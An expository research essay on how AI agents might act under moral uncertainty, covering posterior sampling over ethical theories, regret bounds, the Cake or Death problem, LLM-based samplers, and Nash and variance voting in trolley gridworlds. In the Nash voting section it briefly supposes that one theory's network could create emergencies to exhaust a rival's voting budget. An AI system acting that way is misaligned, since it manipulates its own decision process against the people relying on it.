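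The need to explore doesn't justify posterior sampling here, because the theorem's expectations already include the value of what the agent will learn. Posterior sampling needs some other justification, such as fairness or the difficulty of computing a better policy.

### Do intuitions measure anything moral?

The diner may think that animals don't matter only because she grew up among people who eat them. If her upbringing would have produced that intuition whichever theory was true, the intuition is not evidence about which one is true, and her credence in A stays at 0.2. She should then abstain, however strong the intuition is.

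More realistically, she will be unsure where the intuition came from. Suppose there is an even chance that upbringing alone produced it, and otherwise the usual 10 per cent chance of error. The intuition then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if A is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if H is true. Her credence in A falls only to 0.126, and eating meat has an expected score of −2.6. With these numbers, the intuition justifies eating meat only if the chance that it came from upbringing alone is below about 35 per cent. The formula can therefore accommodate the objection, but the decision now depends on a probability that the diner must get from another source, such as psychology or history.

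Asking herself again won't help much. Hänni and Popper consider someone who has an intuition against eating meat for dinner and later has the same intuition about eating it as a late-night snack. Under a sensible version of H, both intuitions come from the same fault, as with the stuck "approve" button, so the second should hardly change the credences.

A different objection is that ethical theories don't predict intuitions, just as they don't predict how often a bystander will press "approve". Hänni and Popper follow Beckstead in assuming that intuitions can carry moral information. As with rewards, the evidence then tests each theory together with an assumption about where the data come from. Scientists make similar assumptions about their instruments, but they can check a scale against a known weight. Intuitions can't be checked this way, because there is no moral proposition that everyone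 already accepts as true.

Some philosophers would object that ethics, like mathematics, depends on reasoning, not observation. Sevilla's *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics* reports Beckstead's answer that Bayesian updating is a reasonable approximation of how people change their minds as they think. For example, a student who wonders whether every differentiable function is continuous may become more confident after trying some examples. The comparison supports updating for reasoners who haven't yet worked out what follows from what they know. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the examples because it would already know the theorem. Hänni and Popper's agent can learn because the moral facts in their model are hidden from it, and reasoning alone would not reveal them.

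Attaching credences to whole theories may also be a mistake. Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that an agent should instead divide its credence among normative hypotheses that don't amount to theories, and argued that it could then maximise expected value without comparing values between theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the difficulty of justifying value comparisons isn't specific to theories, though he thinks Carr's method can still be put into practice. One of his examples is the question of whether fish suffering is as intrinsically bad as human suffering. An agent unsure of the answer still has to compare what is at stake if it is yes with what is at stake if it is no.

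Narrower hypotheses are easier to learn about from intuitions. An intuition about fish bears directly on a hypothesis about fish, but it bears on utilitarianism only through further assumptions about what counts as well-being and who has it. Hänni and Popper's theorem could accommodate narrow hypotheses, since it requires only that a theory have a scoring function and some predictions about intuitions. But the scoring function has to cover everything the agent might do, and a view about fish gives no score to breaking a promise. The agent would therefore have to combine its answers to many narrow questions into complete utility functions before it could act on them.

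## Drawing a theory from the posterior and acting on it

An agent with credences over complete utility functions can draw one theory from the posterior and follow it for a while, instead of averaging the functions. For Hänni and Popper's diner, one available alternative scored higher than this policy under both theories. Engineers still use posterior sampling for problems as varied as route planning and product recommendation, as described in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017). The method learns quickly when an agent faces the same kind of choice many times.

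### From medical treatments to whole policies

The method comes from medicine. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, accepted that an argument based on a few observations is weak, but saw no objection to using them when someone has to act before more can be collected. A doctor choosing between two treatments for a waiting patient is in that position.

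Thompson's rule was to calculate the probability that the first treatment is better and to give it to that fraction of the next patients. Suppose one patient has received each treatment, and only the first patient recovered. If every cure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the first treatment's cure rate $x$ now has posterior density $2x$, and the probability that the second treatment's rate is lower than $x$ is $1-(1-x)^2$. The probability that the first treatment is better is therefore

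$$\int_0^1 2x\left[1-(1-x)^2\right]dx = \frac{5}{6},$$

so five of the next six patients should receive it. A doctor gets the same proportion on average by drawing a plausible cure rate for each treatment from the posterior and choosing the treatment with the higher draw.

Thompson conceded that his rule was not optimal, but he expected it to spare many patients the inferior treatment. In *Celebrating 70*, an interview with Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), the statistician Don Berry points out that Thompson wrote of fixing the fraction of patients given each treatment and didn't quite tell doctors to randomise. Berry later adapted the rule for cancer trials because the optimal strategies were hard to follow and didn't randomise. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, uses a generalised version. It has advanced nine of 23 treatments to the last phase of testing, according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives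 on Clinical Trials* by Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026).

Matching choices to probabilities can be wasteful. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time wins 70 per cent of their bets by always calling heads, but only 58 per cent by calling heads seven times in ten. Ortega and Braun reply that the doctor does not know the cure rates, and so can learn from each choice. Even then, the rule is not optimal. When the treatments are independent and later results are discounted at a constant rate, a calculation called the Gittins index gives the best choice exactly.

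An agent in an MDP makes a series of connected decisions, unlike a doctor who makes one per patient. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to MDPs by drawing a complete MDP, with its rewards and transition probabilities, and following the best policy for it. One test had five states in a row. Moving forward earned nothing until the agent reached the last state, where it could earn 10 per step, while returning to the start earned 2 immediately. In the first 1,000 steps, Strens's agent collected 3,158 on average, out of a possible 3,677. Q-learning with occasional random actions collected 1,594.

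In a maze with 264 states, sampling did less well at first. It collected a reward of 750 in the first 20,000 steps, while an agent that used its best estimates and sometimes tried neglected actions collected 1,508. By the eighth period of 20,000 steps, the two were about level, with 1,864 for sampling and 1,856 for the other agent.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) gave the first performance guarantee for this method in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. They call it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) and stress that it neither is nor approximates the Bayes-optimal policy.

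### The algorithm with ethical theories as hypotheses

When the hypotheses are ethical utility functions, each episode has five steps:

1. The agent draws a theory $u_k$ with probability equal to its current credence in it.
2. It finds the policy $\pi_k$ with the highest expected total score under $u_k$.
3. It follows that policy for $\tau$ steps, which make up one episode.
4. It records the states it passed through, its actions and the rewards it received.
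5. It updates its credences on those rewards by Bayes' theorem and draws again.

An agent that is also unsure how the world works draws a transition function along with the theory. If the agent already knows the transition function, it can solve one ordinary MDP in advance for each theory, U and D in the promise example, and then only needs to choose which solution to use.

### One draw per episode or one per action

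Strens argued that an agent should keep its hypothesis for a whole trial so that it can explore coherently. Suppose that helping two strangers and getting to the appointment in time each take five consecutive steps. The agent's credences are 0.432 in U and 0.568 in D, and no evidence arrives on the way. If it draws a theory once, at the start, it either helps or keeps its promise. If it draws again before each step, it finishes helping with probability $0.432^5$, or about 0.015, and gets to the appointment with probability $0.568^5$, or about 0.059. About 93 per cent of the time it does neither and so fails under both theories.

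Drawing once per episode has the opposite drawback, because the agent updates only when the episode ends. If a bystander objects halfway through, the agent keeps acting on the same theory. The designer has to choose an episode length that lets the agent complete its duties without committing it for too long to a theory that the evidence has already undermined.

Some tasks have no natural end. In the maze, Strens drew a new hypothesis every 24 steps as well as at the start, because the agent might never get back to the start. Osband and colleagues also tried a rule that begins a new episode whenever the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state doubles. Under that rule, the agent redraws often while inexperienced and less often later. Neither rule depends on whether the agent is partway through keeping a promise.

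### What regret measures

Let $u^*$ be the right utility function, $\pi^*$ the best policy under it, and $V_{u^*}(\pi)$ the score that a policy can expect under $u^*$ in one episode. The regret of episode $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = V_{u^*}(\pi^*) - V_{u^*}(\pi_k),$$

and the agent's total regret is the sum over all episodes. For an ethical utility function, regret is the good the agent failed to do and the wrong it did, according to the true theory. It has nothing to do with remorse.

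The measure adds up losses, so one grave wrong counts the same as a hundred wrongs each a hundredth as grave. A utilitarian might accept this, but it is a much worse fit for a theory on which no later good conduct makes up for certain wrongs.

Regret also brings back the problem of a common scale. The sampler can act without one, since multiplying all of U's scores by 10 changes neither the draw nor the best policy under U. But it does change the expected regret, because the agent would then lose 10 points rather than 1 whenever it kept a promise that U required it to break. A designer therefore can't claim that the sampler's expected regret is low without comparing the theories' scales.

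### The 2013 bound

For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $\tau$ steps, Osband and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] = O\!\left(\tau S\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}\right).$$

The $O$ means that regret grows no faster than a constant times the expression in brackets. If we ignore the logarithm, running the agent four times as long at most doubles this limit, so the limit on average regret per step falls towards zero.

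The regret bound holds for any prior, as long as the true MDP is drawn from that prior. The correct ethical theory is not drawn from a distribution, so for ethical theories the bound describes the regret the agent can expect given its own credences. It also implies that if a theory with prior credence $p$ is true, expected regret is at most $1/p$ times the bound. For a theory with a credence of 0.01, this is a hundred times the bound, and the bound gives no limit for a theory the designer left out.

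Further assumptions are that the agent knows the states, the actions and the length of an episode, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that each episode draws its starting state afresh from the same distribution.

The proof uses the fact that, given the history so far, the true MDP and the drawn one have the same probability distribution. On average, the score that the agent's policy would earn in the drawn MDP therefore equals the score that the best policy would earn in the true one. Expected regret is then the average gap between the score the drawn MDP predicts for the agent's policy and the score that policy earns in the true MDP. The agent loses score only when there is a gap, and a large gap makes its observations differ from the prediction, so it learns.

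This argument assumes that the agent observes the rewards it is trying to maximise. When rewards are only evidence about ethics, the gap may not show up in them. An agent could act wrongly by the true theory in every episode, receive approvals that both theories predicted equally well, and never change its credences. Its regret would then grow in proportion to time. For the bound to apply, the rewards would have to match the true utility function on average.

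*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) improves the 2013 bound from $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ to $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $K$ is the number of episodes. These expressions omit logarithms and a term that matters only early on. With 100 states, the main term is a tenth as large. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case when the rules may change from one step of an episode to the next.

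Earlier improvements required the agent's beliefs about different parts of the MDP to be independent. Ethical theories break that requirement, because a judgement about one broken promise affects the agent's beliefs about lies and rescues. Goo and Hong allow any correlations, but they still assume that the agent samples exactly from its posterior and plans perfectly.

### Why a sampler explores

Many algorithms explore optimistically, treating each poorly understood option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. A posterior sampler instead explores by acting on the unlikely hypotheses it sometimes draws, and it draws them less often as the posterior concentrates on one hypothesis.

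Osband and colleagues compared posterior sampling with UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm, on RiverSwim, a chain of six states. The agent can collect a small reward by drifting downstream or a much larger one by swimming upstream, though most attempts to move upstream fail. Over 10,000 steps, in episodes of 20, posterior sampling's total regret averaged 69, while UCRL2's was 1,260.

The promise example shows the same effect. Suppose that bystanders react only when the agent breaks a promise. With a credence of 0.432 in U, an agent that applies MEC to one case at a time keeps every promise, sees no reactions and never learns, so its expected regret stays at 0.432 in every case. The sampler's expected regret is higher in the first case, at 0.491, because it may wrongly keep a promise or wrongly break one. But it sometimes breaks a promise and learns from the reaction, so its expected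 regret falls to 0.439 in the second case and 0.392 in the third. After four cases, its total expected regret is lower than that of the agent using MEC.

The sampler breaks the promise with probability 0.432 whether it expects a thousand more cases or none because, unlike the Bayes-optimal agent, it doesn't weigh the benefit of learning against the expected loss.

### Sampling in Cake or Death

If the agent in Armstrong's problem knew which theory was true, it would do best by baking a cake under the cake theory or killing three people under the death theory. Asking can't improve the score in either case, and any small penalty or delay makes it worse than acting at once. An agent that samples a theory plans as though it already knew that theory was true, so it has no reason to ask. An agent that keeps its draw for the whole episode would ignore the reply even if it did ask.

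The table gives expected scores for one round with even credences, first with the original payoffs and then with a score of −100 for killing when the cake theory is true.

| Policy | Original payoffs | −100 for killing wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then follow the answer | 2 | 2 |
| Kill without asking | 1.5 | −48.5 |
| Bake without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Posterior sampling | 1.0 | −24 |

With the original payoffs, baking averages 0.5 and killing averages 1.5, so the sampler, which does each half the time, averages 1. MEC without asking averages 1.5. The new penalty makes MEC bake, but the sampler still kills half the time because killing is still best under the death theory. It kills wrongly one time in four and averages −24.

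Sampling a theory can do badly even when the credence in the death theory is low. If that credence is 0.01, baking is worth 0.99, while the sampler averages about −0.01 because its rare killings cancel the value of all the cakes.

An optimistic agent would do even worse. It would act on the theory with the highest achievable score, and since three deaths score 3 and a cake scores 1, it would kill every time.

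If the sampler faces the same problem repeatedly and the programmer always reacts truthfully to its actions, the sampler learns the right theory in the first round and makes no more mistakes. Its total expected regret is 1 with the original payoffs and 26 with the penalty, however many rounds follow. Over 1,000 rounds, a regret of 26 averages 0.026 per round. This is excellent learning by the usual standard, even though the first round carried a one-in-four chance of three wrongful killings.

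If nobody reacts, the sampler's credences stay at 0.5. It never asks, so it loses an average of 1 point per round indefinitely, or 26 points per round with the penalty.

In any case, a guarantee about long runs is of little use here. With the constants from Osband and colleagues' appendix, and with three states, three actions and two-step episodes, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the agent has played about 20,000 rounds.

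### When an act is final

An agent can have low average regret despite a terrible first episode, because it can apply what it learned there to later episodes. The 2013 theorem assumes that each episode starts afresh, whatever the agent did in the last one. This can hold if the agent breaks a promise and then meets a new pair of strangers, but it fails if the agent kills someone, because a new episode doesn't bring that person back.

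Suppose $N$ rounds are planned, but a wrongful killing ends the series, perhaps because the programmer switches the agent off. With even credences, the sampler has a 0.25 chance of killing wrongly in the first round and so losing the $N-1$ cakes it could have baked later. Its expected regret is therefore at least $0.25(N-1)$, which grows linearly with $N$. Learning can't reduce this loss, because the agent discovers its mistake only after its last choice.

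Dropping the episodes doesn't help with irreversible acts. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) proves a bound for an agent that never resets, but only in a communicating MDP, where some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. Osband and colleagues quote a similar bound for UCRL2 that is proportional to $D$, the average time the fastest policy takes to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. If an act is irreversible, no policy leads back, so $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

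A designer could restore the theorem's assumptions by treating the agent's whole existence as one episode. The agent would then draw a single theory at the start and never use anything it learned.

The algorithm does not distinguish reversible mistakes from irreversible ones. The designer would have to forbid irreversible acts, or replace the draw with a more pessimistic rule wherever such an act is possible.

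### A floor under every credence

Posterior sampling does well over time because it gradually stops drawing false theories. Armstrong has suggested keeping the probability of every plausible utility function above some minimum, so that a core of several moralities can never be eliminated.

Armstrong asks how bad it would be for an AI to choose the wrong theory. In his example, one theory leads to a trillion trillion people with superb lives, and the other to a trillion people whose lives are better still. Judged by either theory, the other's outcome might be a million times worse. Yet both outcomes look good to most people now, and Armstrong would not accept a 99.9999 per cent risk of human extinction to get the better theory. He adds that people could come to hold many different values without being coerced or manipulated, so outcomes should not be judged only by the theory people end up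 with.

The floor makes a sampler's regret grow linearly. A reader raised this as a general objection, expecting an agent that keeps acting on a wrong moral theory to do as badly as one that never stops trying a bad option. Suppose the cake theory is true, the evidence for it is overwhelming, and a floor holds the death theory's credence at 0.01. The sampler then kills in one round out of a hundred for as long as it runs. With the penalty of 100, each killing scores 101 less than a cake, so the sampler loses about 1 point per round on average, which is the full value of a cake.

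The objection has less force against maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). With credences of 0.99 and 0.01, an MEC agent values baking at 0.99 and killing at 0.03 even without the penalty, so it always bakes and has zero regret. A credence floor makes such an agent choose wrongly only when the false theory's stakes are at least about a hundred times those of the true one.

Armstrong replied that using these moral theories to measure regret is the mistake he was arguing against. He also intended the floor for judging how good different moralities are, not for guiding the AI's decisions or training. That answers the objection, since an agent that doesn't act on the floor doesn't repeat the false theory's mistakes. But his reply also gives up the standard that the regret theorems use. If no single theory determines what counts as a loss, a proof that the sampler soon follows the true theory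 no longer shows that it does well.

### Choosing for information

The sampler ignores the question in Cake or Death because it never considers what an action would teach it. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that does. At each turn the agent chooses its probabilities of action so as to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret this turn})^2}{\text{information gained about the best action}}.$$

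The information gained from an action is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which action is best, and it can be measured in bits. An action with some regret is acceptable if it provides enough information.

Suppose the agent plays Cake or Death over many turns. Asking takes a turn and scores 0, and nobody reacts to cakes or killings. An agent that knew the right theory would average 2 per turn. With even credences, the options compare as follows.

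| Option | Expected regret, original payoffs | Expected regret, −100 for killing wrongly | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Kill | 0.5 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |

With the penalty, the ratio is lowest when the agent is certain to ask. After asking, it knows which theory is right and makes no more mistakes, whereas posterior sampling would have killed people on about half of all turns without learning anything.

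The original payoffs give a worse result. If the agent asks with probability $x$ and otherwise kills, the ratio is $(0.5+1.5x)^2/x$, which is lowest when $x$ is 1/3. On average, the agent would kill on two turns before asking, even with a million turns left, because the rule depends only on the present turn. A Bayes-optimal agent would ask at once if more than three turns followed, since asking instead of killing loses 1.5 points now and gains 0.5 on each later turn.

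Russo and Van Roy's bound on regret depends on the entropy of the best action, which measures the agent's uncertainty about what to do. This is useful in ethics because an agent may be unsure which of many theories is right even when they all agree about the case at hand. The entropy is 1 bit if the agent has equal credence in two theories that recommend different acts, and 0 if it is unsure among a hundred theories that all recommend the same act. But expected regret averages losses across theories, so the bound requires a common scale, which posterior sampling does not need.

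### Language models as samplers

A computer can easily store and update two credences, but moral views expressed in ordinary language are harder to fit into a formula. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, show one way to run posterior sampling in words. One language model describes in writing what the agent knows and how sure it is. A second reads this description, which serves as the posterior, and produces one hypothesis that fits it. A third chooses actions as if the hypothesis were true. At the end of each episode, the first model revises the description.

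In test puzzles, the agent had to discover a hidden fact, such as a three-digit code with 720 possibilities or the target word in Wordle. It had eight attempts at the code and six at the word. It explored more effectively than the other language-model agents tested, although none of its prompts told it to explore.

Drawing fairly from the posterior was harder. In one task the agent chose 100 times among five options, one of which paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. When the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, was 1 or lower, the hypotheses it was supposed to sample at random often favoured whichever option had done best so far. At 1.2 it explored much more like ordinary Thompson sampling and had lower regret, though the test had only 20 runs. The same bias would be hard to notice with ethical theories. A model that is given "U 0.6,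 D 0.4" and nearly always produces U is following My Favourite Theory, even if its designer calls the method Thompson sampling.

Agents built on language models also struggled with long plans whose outcomes depended on chance. On a RiverSwim chain with three states, the regret of an agent using GPT-4o grew almost linearly with time. With o1-mini instead, the agent matched ordinary posterior sampling on three states, but its regret grew linearly when a fourth was added. The GPT-4o agent sometimes misread the probabilities in its own hypothesis, and rarely, an update dropped a fact it had already learned. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones may handle longer chains.

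In a customer-service task, the model had to write its own prior, a list of possible causes of a customer's problem. Sometimes the list left out the true cause. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the true cause was included, without telling the agent which one it was, the agent did far better than the other designs. A language model that lists candidate ethical theories could also leave out the correct one, and nobody would have a known answer to check the list against.

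Later work uses looser versions of the idea. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes the verbal posterior as deliberately sacrificing statistical rigour for tractability. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a robot's learning system draws a written instruction instead of a model of the world, and each instruction produces a different policy. A model that handles images and text then refines the instructions using the results. An older alternative, *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trains a network whose behaviour can amount to posterior sampling, although nobody programs the updates.

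A designer could adapt the robot system to ethics by drawing an instruction, such as "keep every promise", for each episode. The regret bounds would not apply to this agent because they require draws from the exact posterior. The list of instructions, as revised by a model, might not match the posterior for any prior and likelihood.

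## Trolley experiments with several ethical theories

An agent that averages its ethical theories, rather than sampling one, has to know how a unit of utility under one theory compares with a unit under another. Ecoffet and Lehman looked for rules that let every theory count even when nobody can put the theories on a common scale, and tested them on small versions of the trolley problem. The designer supplies the agent's credence in each theory, so the experiments cover only how the agent should act given those credences.

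### The environments and the training

In a trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts or stops it in a way that harms somebody else. In Ecoffet and Lehman's version, the trolley moves one tile to the right at each step and will hit X people further along the track. The agent can move up, down, left or right. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track.

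In the classic problem, one bystander stands on the side track. In the double problem there are two, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. A third version adds a guard, and the agent must lie to him before it can push the man. The doomsday problem is the classic one with an extra action that harms a very large number of people.

The utilitarian function counts everyone who comes to harm. The deontological function counts only harm that the agent causes, and it treats pushing a man as worse than diverting a trolley.

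| Problem | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Trolley diverted, hits 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Double | Large man pushed | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Trolley diverted, hits 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Trolley diverted, hits 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
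| Doomsday | Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The agents trained for 10 million steps, with a new value of X between 1 and 10 in every episode and a wide range of credences. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each trained agent on combinations of 300 credences and 300 values of X and plotted what it did. They trained each variant only once. Some agents never settled, and for those they picked the plot they judged to show the equilibrium best. The plots illustrate how each rule works, but they are weak evidence of how reliably an agent would learn to follow it.

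### Multiplying one theory's scores by ten

With even credences in the classic problem, diverting the trolley has an expected score of −1 and doing nothing has one of −X/2, so an agent that follows MEC diverts the trolley if X is above 2. Ecoffet and Lehman also multiplied deontology's scores by ten. This doesn't change the theory's preferences, but diverting now scores −5.5, so the agent diverts only if X is above 11. Since X never exceeded 10, an agent with even credences would never divert the trolley. Utilitarianism measures people harmed and deontology measures something like responsibility for harm, so there is no fact about which version has the right units.

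If $c$ is the credence in utilitarianism and $k$ is the number that multiplies deontology's scores, MEC diverts the trolley when

$$c\,(X-1) > k\,(1-c).$$

Multiplying a theory's scores by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying the odds on it by ten. In the promise example, two disapprovals in a row multiplied the odds on D by about 12, and an arbitrary choice of units could cancel most of that. Any learner that applies MEC to its posterior has this problem, because its behaviour depends on each credence multiplied by the theory's unit, and the evidence may have updated only the credence.

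Defenders of MEC accept this limit. *Why Maximize Expected Choice Worthiness?* (2018) argues for the rule only where every theory measures how much better one option is than another, in comparable units. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using MEC to merge comparable theories and finding another rule for the rest. They also allow that a common scale might be difficult, but not impossible, to find. Researchers could ask experts for scores directly, or try to infer a scale from what people recommend under moral uncertainty.

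Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues more radically that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory. A gridworld agent with two short score tables can still compute a weighted sum, but his result casts doubt on the idea that this sum approximates some true expected value over all moral theories, which a better list of theories would estimate more accurately. Replacing MEC with another rule doesn't avoid the difficulty, because Côté also argues that every theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

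### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative is to treat the theories as voters. A theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers, a principle they call proportional say. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 limits what any such rule can achieve. A deterministic voting rule can't meet all three of these conditions:

- No voter chosen in advance dictates the result.
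- If every voter prefers A to B, then B doesn't win (Pareto efficiency).
- If A wins over B, adding a third option doesn't make B win (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to MEC because MEC compares the theories' scores on a common scale, which the voters in the theorem lack. Lotteries might also avoid the theorem, but Ecoffet and Lehman reject them because an agent that picks a theory by lottery often enough will eventually act on even a very improbable one.

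Under the first rule, Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory. At every step, each network casts a positive or negative vote of any size on each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total. Each network has the same voting budget for the whole episode, and larger votes use more of it. The credences scale the votes rather than the budgets, because scaling the budgets can reverse a result when the designer splits one theory into two variants. Each network learns to maximise its own theory's score, so training is a game between the networks. It should end in a Nash equilibrium, where no network could raise its score by changing only its own votes.

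In the classic problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track. Each episode contains only one decision that matters, so both networks use their whole voting budget on it whether the stakes are high or low. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to stakes when an episode contained two trolley problems in a row and the number of people in the second was hidden from the networks during the first. A network could then benefit from saving its budget if few people were in danger in the first problem.

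Nash voting's second fault was that it almost never diverted the trolley in the double problem. Diverting is neither theory's first choice, but it is a compromise that saves all X people and kills two others without the agent pushing anyone. Instead, the theory with the higher credence, even by a small margin, got its first choice. Ecoffet and Lehman attributed this partly to the networks having exact information about which opponent they faced. When they trained each network against a randomly chosen opponent, which sometimes followed a version of deontology with different scores, the agent occasionally compromised.

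Nash voting was also hard to train. When Ecoffet and Lehman ran two double problems in a row, the agent's behaviour never became stable, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. They also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that one theory's network could create emergencies to make another theory spend its budget.

### Variance voting

A network that exaggerates a slight preference can force its way on Nash voting. Variance voting prevents this by requiring votes to reflect what the theory really prefers. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total score theory $i$ can expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy that the theories jointly produce. Shifting these numbers or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the theory's preferences, so its votes must have the form

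$$\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \beta_i(s)}{\alpha_i}.$$

Suppose that a vote's price is its square and that the sequence of states is fixed. The shift $\beta_i(s)$ gives every action the same bonus or penalty, so it can't affect the result, and the cheapest choice is the average score over the $k$ available actions, $\mu_i(s)$. The theory then makes $\alpha_i$ as small as its budget allows, to maximise the size of its votes. With a budget of $k$ per step, the best value is $\alpha_i = \sigma_i$, where

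$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\right].$$

This is the variance of the theory's scores across actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters. The theory's vote for an action is therefore

$$V_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

The agent multiplies each theory's vote by its credence $C_i$ in that theory, adds up the products and takes the action with the largest total. A theory that always scores the actions equally has zero variance and contributes no vote. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten also multiplies its $\sigma_i$ by ten, so the votes stay the same, and in the experiment the agent behaved the same way with the original and rescaled scores.

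Variance voting responded to the stakes in the classic problem and readily compromised in the double one. The formula gives a rough range for the compromise if the double problem is treated as a single choice, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10. With ten people on the track, the agent does nothing when its credence in utilitarianism is below about 0.14, diverts the trolley when it is between about 0.14 and 0.80, and pushes the man when it is higher.

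The rule is sensitive to stakes because it averages over states. If the agent rescaled the scores separately for each decision, two theories that disagreed about two options would always cast votes of the same size, and the theory with the higher credence would always win, as in Nash voting. But averaging also means that stakes are measured relative to whatever the agent usually faces. In the classic problem, treated as a single choice, an agent with even credences diverts the trolley if X is above 6.2 when it has trained on 1 to 10 people, but only if X is above 58 when it has trained on 1 to 100. Variance voting removes the arbitrary choice of units, but the choice of training cases has a similar effect.

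### The doomsday option

Variance voting is Pareto efficient once training has settled, so by Arrow's theorem it must sometimes violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. It does so in the doomsday problem. Both theories rank doomsday last and the agent never chose it, yet adding it made the agent do nothing in many situations where it had previously diverted the trolley. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and only −10 under deontology, so it increases the utilitarian variance much more. As a result, the difference between hitting one person and hitting X people almost disappears from the utilitarian vote.

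The table gives the number of people X must exceed before the agent diverts the trolley. As before, the calculation treats each problem as a single choice with X spread evenly between 1 and 10. The gridworld agents make several moves per episode, so their exact boundaries differ.

| Credence in utilitarianism | MEC | MEC, deontology × 10 | Variance voting | Variance voting, with doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
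| 0.25 | 4 | 31 | 16.6 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

In this calculation, the unused option shifts the decision more than multiplying deontology's scores by ten does under MEC. A designer could delete any option that every theory ranks last, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third theory that favors doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring the option back. The extra option did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence but not Pareto efficiency.

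Philosophers have proposed other ways of normalising scores. Leicht (2023) gives each theory a fixed total of choiceworthiness to distribute over the options, by analogy with cumulative voting, in which each voter divides a set number of votes among the candidates. The total must be redistributed whenever an option is added, so this method also seems sensitive to irrelevant alternatives.

### Actions in sequence

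The philosophers who developed variance voting considered single choices, but an agent on a grid makes a series of small ones and needs to predict its own later behaviour correctly. Q-learning evaluates an action as if the agent will do the best thing afterwards. With several theories, each theory's evaluation would be based on the agent later doing what that theory considers best, even though that theory may be outvoted at the next step.

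The guard problem shows how this can cause harm. Lying doesn't itself matter under utilitarianism, but it makes it possible to push the man. Q-learning calculates the utilitarian vote for lying as if the push will follow. The agent lies, but deontology wins the next vote, so the agent doesn't push him. This outcome is worse than staying silent under deontology and no better under utilitarianism.

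Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by training each theory's estimate on the action the agent actually takes next:

$$y_i = W_i(s,a,s') + \gamma_i\,Q_i(s',a').$$

Here $W_i$ is the theory's score for the current step and $a'$ is the agent's next action. With this method, called Variance-SARSA, the agent rarely lied without pushing, and the paper attributes those cases to unstable training.

Variance-SARSA does not always converge. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a problem in which two theories with equal credence favour different branches. Whichever branch the agent takes, the states along it raise the variance of the theory that favoured it, so the other theory wins the next vote. The agent then switches branches, and the same thing happens in reverse. A policy that chose each branch half the time would be stable. They outline an algorithm that might find such a policy but did not test it.

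### Changing the credences without retraining

A Bayesian agent's credences change with every reward, and retraining after each change would be impractical. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid retraining by giving the networks the credences as an input, alongside the positions on the grid and the value of X. The networks train on many different credences, so the designer can later enter new ones and the agent's behaviour changes immediately. Variance voting also needs a network that learns to predict each theory's variance from the credences, because the variance depends on which states the agent visits, and those depend on the credences.

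To turn this into a Bayesian learner, a designer would have to add a prior, a likelihood $P(r \mid s,a,u)$ for each reward, and a source of rewards outside the theories, such as a bystander. The scores $W_i$ don't supply the likelihood.

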